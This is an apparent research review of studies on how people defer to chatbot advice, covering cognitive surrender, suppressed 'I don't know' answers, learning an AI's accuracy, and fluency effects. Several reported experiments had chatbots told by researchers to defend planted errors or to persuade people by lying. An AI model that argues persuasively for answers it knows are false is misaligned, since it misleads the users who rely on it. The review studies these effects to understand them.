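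However, the reward and feedback improved people's unaided answers even more. Wrong advice lowered the score by about 12 points without the reward and feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by about 19 points with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). The difference between these losses could be due to chance, because each person answered only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the loss became smaller. Motivated people may have rejected more wrong advice largely because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which let people discover that the chatbot was sometimes wrong.

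People who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. In the investment experiments described earlier, however, people who trusted AI less were no less responsive to its recommendations. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

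People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment. They may just have been better at the puzzles, rather than more suspicious of the chatbot. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, this seems to have been partly because they opened the chat less often. Once they opened it, they followed the chatbot's advice about as often as anyone else.

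### What "cognitive surrender" claims

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the whole, as when they use a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Cognitive surrender is part of a larger theory in which Shaw and Nave add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which happens outside the brain and can support or replace the other two.

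The experiments show that people often gave the chatbot's wrong answers and that its advice strongly affected their accuracy, but not that people stopped thinking. Across the three experiments, people who had opened the chat and received wrong advice adopted it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. That would include people who had thought about the puzzle, such as someone who reached the answer of 10 cents alone and got the same answer from GPT-4o when checking it, or someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

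In another 19.7% of cases, people rejected the wrong advice and gave the right answer. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave count the 19.7% as offloading, although someone who solves the puzzle without the chatbot's help has not offloaded anything. The labels are based on the final answers, so they are weak evidence of how people reached those answers. To find out, researchers could ask for a first answer and then record whether people checked the chatbot's reasoning.

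Shaw and Nave also suggest that people treat the chatbot's replies as authoritative because the replies are fluent and confident. This is plausible, but Shaw and Nave did not compare them with clumsier or more hesitant replies.

Their paper describes surrender as "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system may be the best choice. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, quotes Shaw making the same point. Shaw adds that the puzzles demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not fully represent how people use AI.

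### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The puzzles called for an answer, but in ordinary life people can also say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to a chatbot makes them less likely to do so. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the chatbot's language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

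In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with replies recorded earlier. The share of questions declined was then 44% without the model and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also measured accuracy. For half of the participants, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining earned nothing. The table averages the three experiments and gives the outcome per 100 questions.

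| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake, without AI | 27.5 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| No money at stake, with AI | 9.2 | 89.3 | 1.4 |
| Money at stake, without AI | 29.1 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| Money at stake, with AI | 15.9 | 78.6 | 5.6 |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI doubled the number of wrong answers, adding about 45 per 100 questions. About 26 of these replaced an "I don't know", and 18 replaced answers that people would have got right.

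People still got 9.2% right, which is about what they would have scored by copying every reply. The researchers recorded three replies to each question, and a few were partly right. One described the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, which the paper's answer key accepts. Another described the *Beckham* team's shirts as white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every reply would therefore have been right on one or two of the 18, or 6–11%.

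Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one of the experiments. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it, about two and a half times as high. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Only this second difference fits the paper's summary that confidence "nearly doubled". "I don't know" answers cannot account for the gap between people with and without the AI. Even if everyone who gave that answer had reported zero confidence, the other people without the AI would have averaged only about 36 when no money was at stake.

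Money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4, and they gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less among people with the AI than among people without it, but they found no evidence of such a difference. In the two experiments that reminded people of the money before every question, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about six percentage points among people with the AI, who still gave that answer far less often than people without the AI.

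It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it. In the paper's Experiment 4, the reply appeared automatically next to every question. With no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. In an otherwise identical experiment in which people had to request the advice, it fell from 32% to 2%. Accuracy with the AI was slightly lower when the advice appeared automatically (7% instead of 11%). But people who had to request the advice did so on nearly nine questions in ten, so the two experiments differed little in how often people saw it. The result may not hold for tasks on which people would rarely choose to consult a chatbot.

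Some of the change may reflect low effort. Participants earned a base payment of only 30 pence, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know". A person who wanted to finish quickly might leave the answer blank when working alone but copy the AI's reply when one was available, without being any more willing to answer under uncertainty. Having money at stake should reduce this problem, but the AI's effect was about as large when money was at stake as when it wasn't.

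### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

In the experiments described so far, researchers judged whether people had followed wrong advice only by their final answers. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in what people did while they worked. Their 77 participants used a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors, which the researchers had instructed it to defend if anyone questioned them. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

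A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a program to group similar segments, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low overreliance. They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
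- People with low overreliance sometimes began by reading the task closely without the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- When ranking items, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Those with low overreliance read its reply and then completed the ranking by themselves.
- When summarising the article, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while others made small changes at particular points.
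- Some people with high overreliance paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot.

The last pattern is surprising because asking questions looks like careful checking. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed with it, "and it convinced me". If a chatbot defends its mistakes, questioning it can lead people to accept them. Real chatbots sometimes correct themselves when challenged, so follow-up questions may be more useful outside the experiment.

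The copying patterns are less informative than they seem. In the summary and the trip plan, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by counting the planted errors in the final text. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, so copying raises the score almost by definition. Reading the task first is a more informative sign because it does not by itself remove any errors.

Only nine people showed the pausing pattern, and only seven showed the high-overreliance version of returning to the chatbot for each item. The time limit may also have encouraged hasty copying. Liu and colleagues say they do not have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour, so their patterns are leads for further research. A program that warned users whenever they pasted a paragraph would probably interrupt many people who were using a chatbot sensibly.

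### When following is the better bet

It may have been reasonable for the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study to follow the model's wrong answers. They did not know that someone had chosen the questions to mislead it, and they may have thought it was right as often as chatbots usually are. Marcoccia and colleagues argue instead that this cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the model was nearly always wrong.

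Whether to follow a chatbot depends on how often it is right when the two disagree. Suppose that a question has two options, the chatbot is right with probability p, the person is right with probability u, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

chance that the chatbot is right in a disagreement = p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + u(1 − p)]

For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

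| The person is right alone | Chatbot right, person wrong | Person right, chatbot wrong | Chatbot right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 90% |
| 80% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 69% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% |

Under these assumptions, following the chatbot is the better choice whenever p is greater than u. If Ruth is right 80% of the time, she should switch in every disagreement, even though the chatbot will be wrong in 31% of them. She will follow wrong advice many times without making a bad decision. If she is right 95% of the time, she should keep her own answer.

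The relevant u is Ruth's chance of being right on the question she is answering, which may differ from her average. She might get half of a history test right but be nearly certain about a battle she wrote an essay on. If people who feel that certain are right 95% of the time, she should keep her answer on that question and take the chatbot's on the rest. Choosing this way works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy.

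Guo and colleagues point out that counting how often people accept wrong advice treats two different kinds of mistake alike. Sometimes the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, so choosing either answer was reasonable. Accepting the advice was a clear error of judgement only when the person had a much better chance of being right than the AI.

Experiments with planted errors measure how vulnerable people are when a chatbot is wrong. To estimate the average effect of using one, researchers also need to know how often it is wrong. The first experiment by Shaw and Nave allows a rough estimate, because it included right advice as well. If people respond to each kind of advice as they did there, their accuracy with a chatbot that is right with probability p is

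31.5% + p × (71.0% − 31.5%)

This equals 45.8%, the score of people without the chatbot, when p is about 0.36. People with access to the chatbot therefore score higher than people without it if it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Even in the experiment, where it was wrong half the time, they did slightly better than people without it. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 67%. The estimate applies only to puzzles like these, where many people would have chosen the chatbot's tempting wrong answer anyway. On questions that people usually get right on their own, wrong advice could turn more right answers into wrong ones.

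Step 3.5 Flash is also a poor guide to how often people receive wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues chose it because it was easy to build into their survey. They also put the film questions to three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

Advice that researchers did not select to be wrong seems to mislead people less often. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The AI misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help. The 1.7% is so low partly because it also counts cases in which the AI's advice was right. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, which seldom happened, they misled the teams more than 10% of the time.

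Rejecting advice can also cause mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice was right in about two-thirds of those trials, so overriding it introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. Participants would have made fewer mistakes by following the AI more often, even though they would also have accepted more wrong advice.

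In practice, people rarely know p. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that when people do not know how a source produces its advice, there is no single correct way to respond to it without further assumptions. They gave 377 people the age-guessing task that Caplin and colleagues had used, and let them revise each estimate after an AI said whether the face more likely belonged to someone over or under 21. On average, people moved only seven percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong belief, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. So people do not defer to every AI, and a one-line verdict on someone's age, which most people feel able to judge, seems to sway them much less than a full reply about a film they barely remember.

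### Why deference can still do harm

Even if following the chatbot is often reasonable, two findings remain worrying. One is the rise in confidence. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Those who felt more confident were somewhat more likely to be right, but confidence was about as high after wrong advice as after right advice, so it gave no sign of whether the chatbot had misled them. In the film experiment, people with the AI reported confidence of about 75 out of 100 but answered 10–17% of the questions correctly.

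This confidence may be no more irrational than the decision to follow the chatbot. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right three times in four should be about 75% confident in an answer copied from it. High confidence may therefore come from a mistaken belief about the chatbot, and doesn't show that the person stopped thinking. It still has bad consequences, because people who feel sure of a copied answer have little reason to look it up before acting on it or passing it on.

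The other worry is that people stop saying "I don't know". Even when Ruth should prefer the chatbot's answer to her own, it may be better for her not to answer. Suppose she gains G for a right answer, loses L for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by declining. She should answer only if her chance of being right is greater than L / (G + L). This threshold is 50% if L equals G, and 75% if L is three times G. If Ruth would be right 30% of the time alone and the chatbot is right 60% of the time, she should take its answer when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 75%.

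Marcoccia and colleagues' participants with no money at stake had no financial reason to write "I don't know" rather than copy a reply that might be right, because a wrong answer cost them nothing. The groups with money at stake are therefore the better test. They lost nothing by writing "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Even people without the AI answered somewhat too readily, since only 44% of the answers they gave were right. At ten cents a question, their results amount to an average loss of about five cents over the six questions, compared with about 38 cents for people with the AI.

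## Whether people learn how accurate a chatbot is

Wrong advice would do less harm if people learned from experience when to doubt a chatbot. Ruth might learn its overall accuracy, for example that it is right nine times out of ten. She might learn which kinds of questions it gets wrong, for example that it gets puzzles wrong but not history questions. Or she might notice that a particular answer is wrong as she reads it.

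Knowing only the chatbot's overall accuracy is of limited help. If Ruth learns that the chatbot is usually right, she will probably follow it more often on every question, so she will accept more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice. To accept more correct advice and also reject more wrong advice, she has to judge which kinds of question or which individual answers the chatbot is likely to get right.

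### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, to test whether people learn an adviser's overall accuracy. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. One asks whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool (it falls). Participants in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing.

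After answering all 30 questions, participants discussed five of them with an adviser by text message and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could see how its track record affected people's willingness to switch. In the conditions with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each decision.

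The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The table shows the percentage of participants whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's, grouped by the adviser's record.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | Unsure | 95 | 80 | 61 |
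| 2: no feedback | Unsure | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: conversation, feedback | Confident and right | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | Confident and right | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3: one-line hint, feedback | Confident and right | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | Confident and right | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | Confident, right or wrong | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | Confident, right or wrong | 51 | 45 | – |

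### What feedback changes

Among the 123 students who received feedback in the first experiment, 95% switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question when the adviser had always been right, compared with 61% when it had always been wrong. Some might have switched anyway, because they were unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues assumed that a person with confidence c would switch by chance (1 − c)/2 of the time, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The 61% who switched when the adviser had been wrong four times in a row was still significantly above that baseline.

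The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but without feedback. The adviser's past accuracy no longer made a difference, and about nine in ten students adopted its answer whether it had always been right or always wrong.

Because the earlier experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test for the adviser, which always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The chance baseline was therefore only about 3%.

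The paper's abstract illustrates the effect of feedback with two pairs of figures from the fifth question of this experiment, for students who had conversations. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the adviser on this question meant giving up a right answer that the student had been nearly certain of, so these figures are not general rates of reliance on a chatbot.

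Accurate feedback can make people more vulnerable to an adviser's mistakes if they learn only how accurate it is overall. When the adviser made its first mistake, on the fifth question, students who had seen it proved right four times kept their own right answer 33% of the time, compared with 62% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback.

People can gain trust in a chatbot when they see that it was right, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the third experiment, feedback raised reliance on the accurate adviser from 38% to 67% and lowered reliance on the inaccurate one from 48% to 21%. Reliance had little room to rise in the first two experiments, where about 90% followed the adviser even without feedback. It also started high in the fourth, where 83% of people adopted the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them.

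### What people notice without feedback

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who received no feedback adopted the adviser's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. But resisting several false arguments did not make them warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

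In the second experiment, students rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the always-wrong adviser and 3.0 for the always-right one, yet students followed both equally often. In the first experiment, even with feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% of them still adopted its answer. Having a low opinion of a chatbot may therefore do little to stop people from following its wrong advice.

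Kovach and colleagues looked for a similar reaction in their age-guessing experiment. They selected rounds in which the AI contradicted something a participant was at least 90% sure of and the participant barely moved towards its recommendation, a sign that the advice had seemed plainly wrong. In the next round, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation only about 0.7 percentage points less than they otherwise did. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

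In ordinary life, people can often judge an adviser's accuracy partly by how often it agrees with them, but the design used by Jones and colleagues removed this clue. Someone who is usually right will agree with a good adviser more often than with a bad one. If Ruth gets 70% of two-option questions right, she will agree with an adviser who is always right 70% of the time and with one who is always wrong 30% of the time. In the experiments, however, participants' initial answers to the first four questions were right on two and wrong on two, and the adviser agreed with them on two however accurate it was. Participants therefore could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. When people know a subject well, they may learn more about an adviser's accuracy without feedback than these participants could.

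### One-line hints and human advisers

Some students in the third experiment read a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Across all conditions, 17% of these students adopted the hinted answer on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

With feedback, students who received hints also switched answers more often when the adviser had a good record. The gap between good and bad records was 19 percentage points with hints and 46 in conversation. But the registered test compared odds, which are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. A good record multiplied the odds by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints, and the experiment was not precise enough to distinguish these effects. Students may have learned to follow the adviser's answer as they would any reliable signal, without building a relationship with the adviser.

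The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Over the five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures overstate reliance because they include conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the person already held. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, they ended up with the AI's answer about 71% of the time and the human's about 48% of the time.

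A good record made only the AI significantly more persuasive. The AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while humans persuaded 51% and 45%.

This does not mean that people prefer AI advice to advice from a knowledgeable person. The human advisers were ordinary participants. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, and in 48% of conversations it was not the one they had chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. An adviser who explains a right answer badly may get little credit for it.

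### Whether true arguments persuade better

There is only weak evidence that true claims are much more convincing than false ones. On the fifth question of the first two experiments, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. If true claims were much more convincing, people could tell good advice from bad without knowing the adviser's record.

Jones and colleagues then combined data from all four experiments on 677 disagreements with an AI, using only conversations in which people could not have told from the AI's record whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when its claim was true and 71% of the time when it was false. The estimated advantage of true claims was about one percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident. This advantage came mostly from people who were confident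 and right, since they were harder to talk out of their answer.

These comparisons were not part of the registered plan. The overall advantage also fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers left out 12 conversations in which the AI stopped arguing for its assigned answer. The fourth experiment did include a registered test. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

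The human advisers may have struggled partly because they found lying hard. They succeeded least often, 26% of the time, when they had to defend a false answer that they had rejected themselves.

Confidence gives people only limited protection against false claims. When people felt at least 90% sure of an answer to these questions, they were wrong 45% of the time. People who considered themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting persuasion. People also usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and in those cases true claims had almost no advantage over false ones.

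### How far these results apply

Jones and colleagues told the AI to persuade people, by lying if necessary, whereas an ordinary chatbot may back down when a user objects. People therefore probably followed false advice more often in these experiments than they would in everyday use. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and in the first two experiments they were unsure about the fifth question. Far fewer switched answers in the third experiment, where students had been confident and right.

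The comparison between people with and without feedback is more reliable than these rates, since the AI had the same instructions in both cases. But it comes from students at one American university who had five short conversations in a single session. Someone who uses a chatbot for months may learn in ways that the experiments could not detect, though everyday feedback is rarely as quick or clear as a correct answer on the screen. A person who takes career advice from a chatbot may wait years to see the result, and may never know whether the advice caused it.

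### How fast people learn from feedback

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far each right or wrong answer from an AI moves people's beliefs about its accuracy. 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

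Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here it gives

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of its answers the person has seen so far, including this one. How firmly the person held the initial belief is n, expressed as a number of answers already seen. Suppose Ruth thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and believes this as firmly as if she had seen ten of its answers, eight of them right. After one wrong answer, her belief should change by (0 − 0.8)/(10 + 1), which lowers it by about seven percentage points to 73%.

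Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the formula, so Ruth's estimate would fall to about 76%. To estimate n, Biswas and colleagues asked people in advance what they would believe after a right or a wrong answer. Careless replies to these hypothetical questions could make people look slower to learn than they are. People let the AI answer more often if they thought it more accurate, and less often if they were confident in themselves.

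The formula also shows that the 61% who followed the adviser in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues had not necessarily ignored its mistakes. After four wrong answers in a row, Ruth's belief should fall from 80% to 8/14, or 57%. On the confidence scale in that experiment, participants gave their own answer to the fifth question only about a 60% chance of being right. Someone who started with Ruth's beliefs and learned perfectly from the adviser's record would therefore have thought its answer almost as likely to be right as their own.

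Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. When a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the tasks were unrelated. With real chatbots, some carry-over makes sense, since a model that is better at one task is often better at others. It becomes a problem when a model's abilities are uneven. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot correct their grammar well might trust it to plan a trip, even though it plans trips badly.

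### Which questions a chatbot gets wrong

People cannot test a chatbot on everything, so they have to guess how accurate it is from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how they do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from MMLU and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

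For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes fairly well. It predicted that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). For example, people hardly revise their view of a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry when it gets an easy question about colours right, but they are more likely to when it gets the question wrong.

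It is sensible to predict a person's answers from their earlier ones, because someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. This works less well for language models. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where the players stood after a series of swaps in a soccer match, then failed a question with almost the same wording. In a small side study of chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers more accurately than they predicted a model's.

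These misjudgements can make a better model do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the weaker model sees its limits and asks it only about arithmetic. A user of the stronger model sees it solve a multivariable calculus problem and assumes it can do all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

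Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model is asked 100 and answers them all correctly. The stronger model is asked 300 and answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy in use is only 67%, although it can do everything the weaker model can and more. Its user gets 100 more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so they are worse off than the weaker model's user only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

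To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with people's predicted beliefs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

The reversal is a weak result. At the stricter setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would believe a model's wrong answers. Based on the scores, people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. That difference is tiny for a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The scoring also adjusts for how often each model is wrong, so making fewer mistakes does not raise GPT-4's score. The beliefs came from a program trained on people's responses,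 not from people who had used these models. The calculus example therefore shows how a better model could do worse in use, but the comparison does not establish that GPT-4 did.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people misjudge AI's accuracy because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, an early version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

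Feedback did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and learned each time whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the problems in an easy set and 23% in a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to choose humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers like a person, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When it appeared as a neutral "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. Giving the AI every problem made a fairly small difference to the number solved. On ten problems of each kind, participants would solve 14.4 on average with the best policy and 13.2 by relying on the AI alone.

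People can also infer too much from a mistake that looks strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless replies from a parenting chatbot that was usually right. Some replies misread the question in a way a person might, while others were just as useless but unlike a mistake a person would make. After the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot instead of to ordinary articles, compared with 49% after the more humanlike ones.

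Researchers are also trying to teach people a model's weaknesses directly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) presents a method in which a language model compares the questions an AI gets right with those it gets wrong, then describes the difference in words that users can learn.

### Why rare errors are hard to learn from

As models improve, their users see fewer mistakes to learn from. If a chatbot has a probability e of being wrong on each question, independently of the others, the chance that a user sees no mistakes in n answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. The figures in the table are for a user who finds out after every answer whether it was right.

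| Share of answers that are wrong | Average number of answers per mistake | Chance of no mistakes in 20 answers | Chance of no mistakes in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 37% |

Without feedback, users learn only from the mistakes they notice. If a user notices one mistake in five, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will seem to be wrong 1% of the time.

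Learning which kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong is even harder. Suppose that a tenth of Ruth's questions are puzzles and that the chatbot makes mistakes only on these. If it fails every puzzle, its overall accuracy is 90%, and after 100 questions she will have seen it fail all of the roughly ten puzzles she gave it. If it fails one puzzle in ten, its overall accuracy is 99%. After ten puzzles, there is a 35% chance that she has seen no mistakes, and one mistake would not show her that the chatbot fails only on puzzles.

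People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, a 2025 comparison of people and language models, calls this one of the most robust findings about decisions based on experience. Someone who has seen a chatbot make one mistake in 100 answers may therefore act as if it never makes any.

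On most questions, learning how accurate a chatbot is matters less as its mistakes become rarer. A person who always follows a chatbot that is right 99% of the time gets 99 answers out of 100 right, so learning when to doubt it could add at most one more. It matters much more when a single mistake could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose of a drug, because the user may never have seen the chatbot fail before that mistake.

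## How fluent and confident wording affects what people believe

A user who has never seen a chatbot fail on a certain kind of question has to judge its answer largely by how it reads. Fluency is how smooth, complete and conversational a text is, including its grammar and length, whether or not it is true. Fluent text often also expresses certainty and warmth, which are separate features. The table shows how each of these three features could vary in a wrong reply to Ruth's question about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%.

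| Feature | Less of it | More of it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth grammar | "Up 20, down 20, is same, so A." | "The rise and the cut are equal, so they cancel out. The answer is A." |
| Length | "The answer is A." | "The answer is A. A percentage is a share of a hundred, so a rise of 20 and a cut of 20 leave the price where it began." |
| Expressed certainty | "I'm not sure, but I think it's A." | "It's definitely A." |
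| Conversational manner | "Answer: A." | "You asked how the two prices compare, so let's follow your shop through both steps. That gives A." |
| Warmth | "The answer is A." | "What a great question! The answer is A. I'd be happy to look at another one with you!" |

None of these changes makes A more likely to be right. To measure the effect of one, an experiment should vary it and keep everything else the same. This is hard because a longer reply usually contains more reasons and a warmer one contains more words. Expressed certainty is also a special case because it can indicate whether an answer is right. If a chatbot wrote "I'm not sure" mainly when it was wrong, Ruth should take that into account.

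### Why smooth text seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in a statement. In experiments, people are somewhat more likely to judge a statement true if they have read it before, or if its colour stands out from the background. A common explanation is that statements that are easy to read feel familiar, and familiar statements are often true.

There was also a good reason to take polished writing as a sign of competence. Before language models, someone who wrote a clear, complete explanation of a maths problem usually understood it. Suppose that 60% of people's explanations are right, and that 80% of the right ones are polished but only 30% of the wrong ones. The chance that a polished explanation is right is then

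0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

So polish raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 80%. But a chatbot writes almost everything smoothly. If 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones are polished, the same calculation gives 60.2%, so polish is almost no evidence of accuracy. A reader who still assumed that a polished answer had an 80% chance of being right would be about 20 points too confident. These figures are invented, but any sign of quality is weak evidence if it is about as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

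Right and wrong chatbot answers seem to look much alike. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated whether answers about gardening, maths and medicine gave them enough information to judge the answers' accuracy. Right answers averaged 3.45 and wrong ones 3.38, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

In the CheckMate study, Collins and colleagues (2024) had people question language models about mathematics and rate the replies. Participants rated some incorrect answers as correct when using chat-tuned models, which had further training for conversation. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the study provides little evidence of how often this happens today. It also didn't compare the answers with plainer versions, so participants might have missed the mistakes however the models had worded them.

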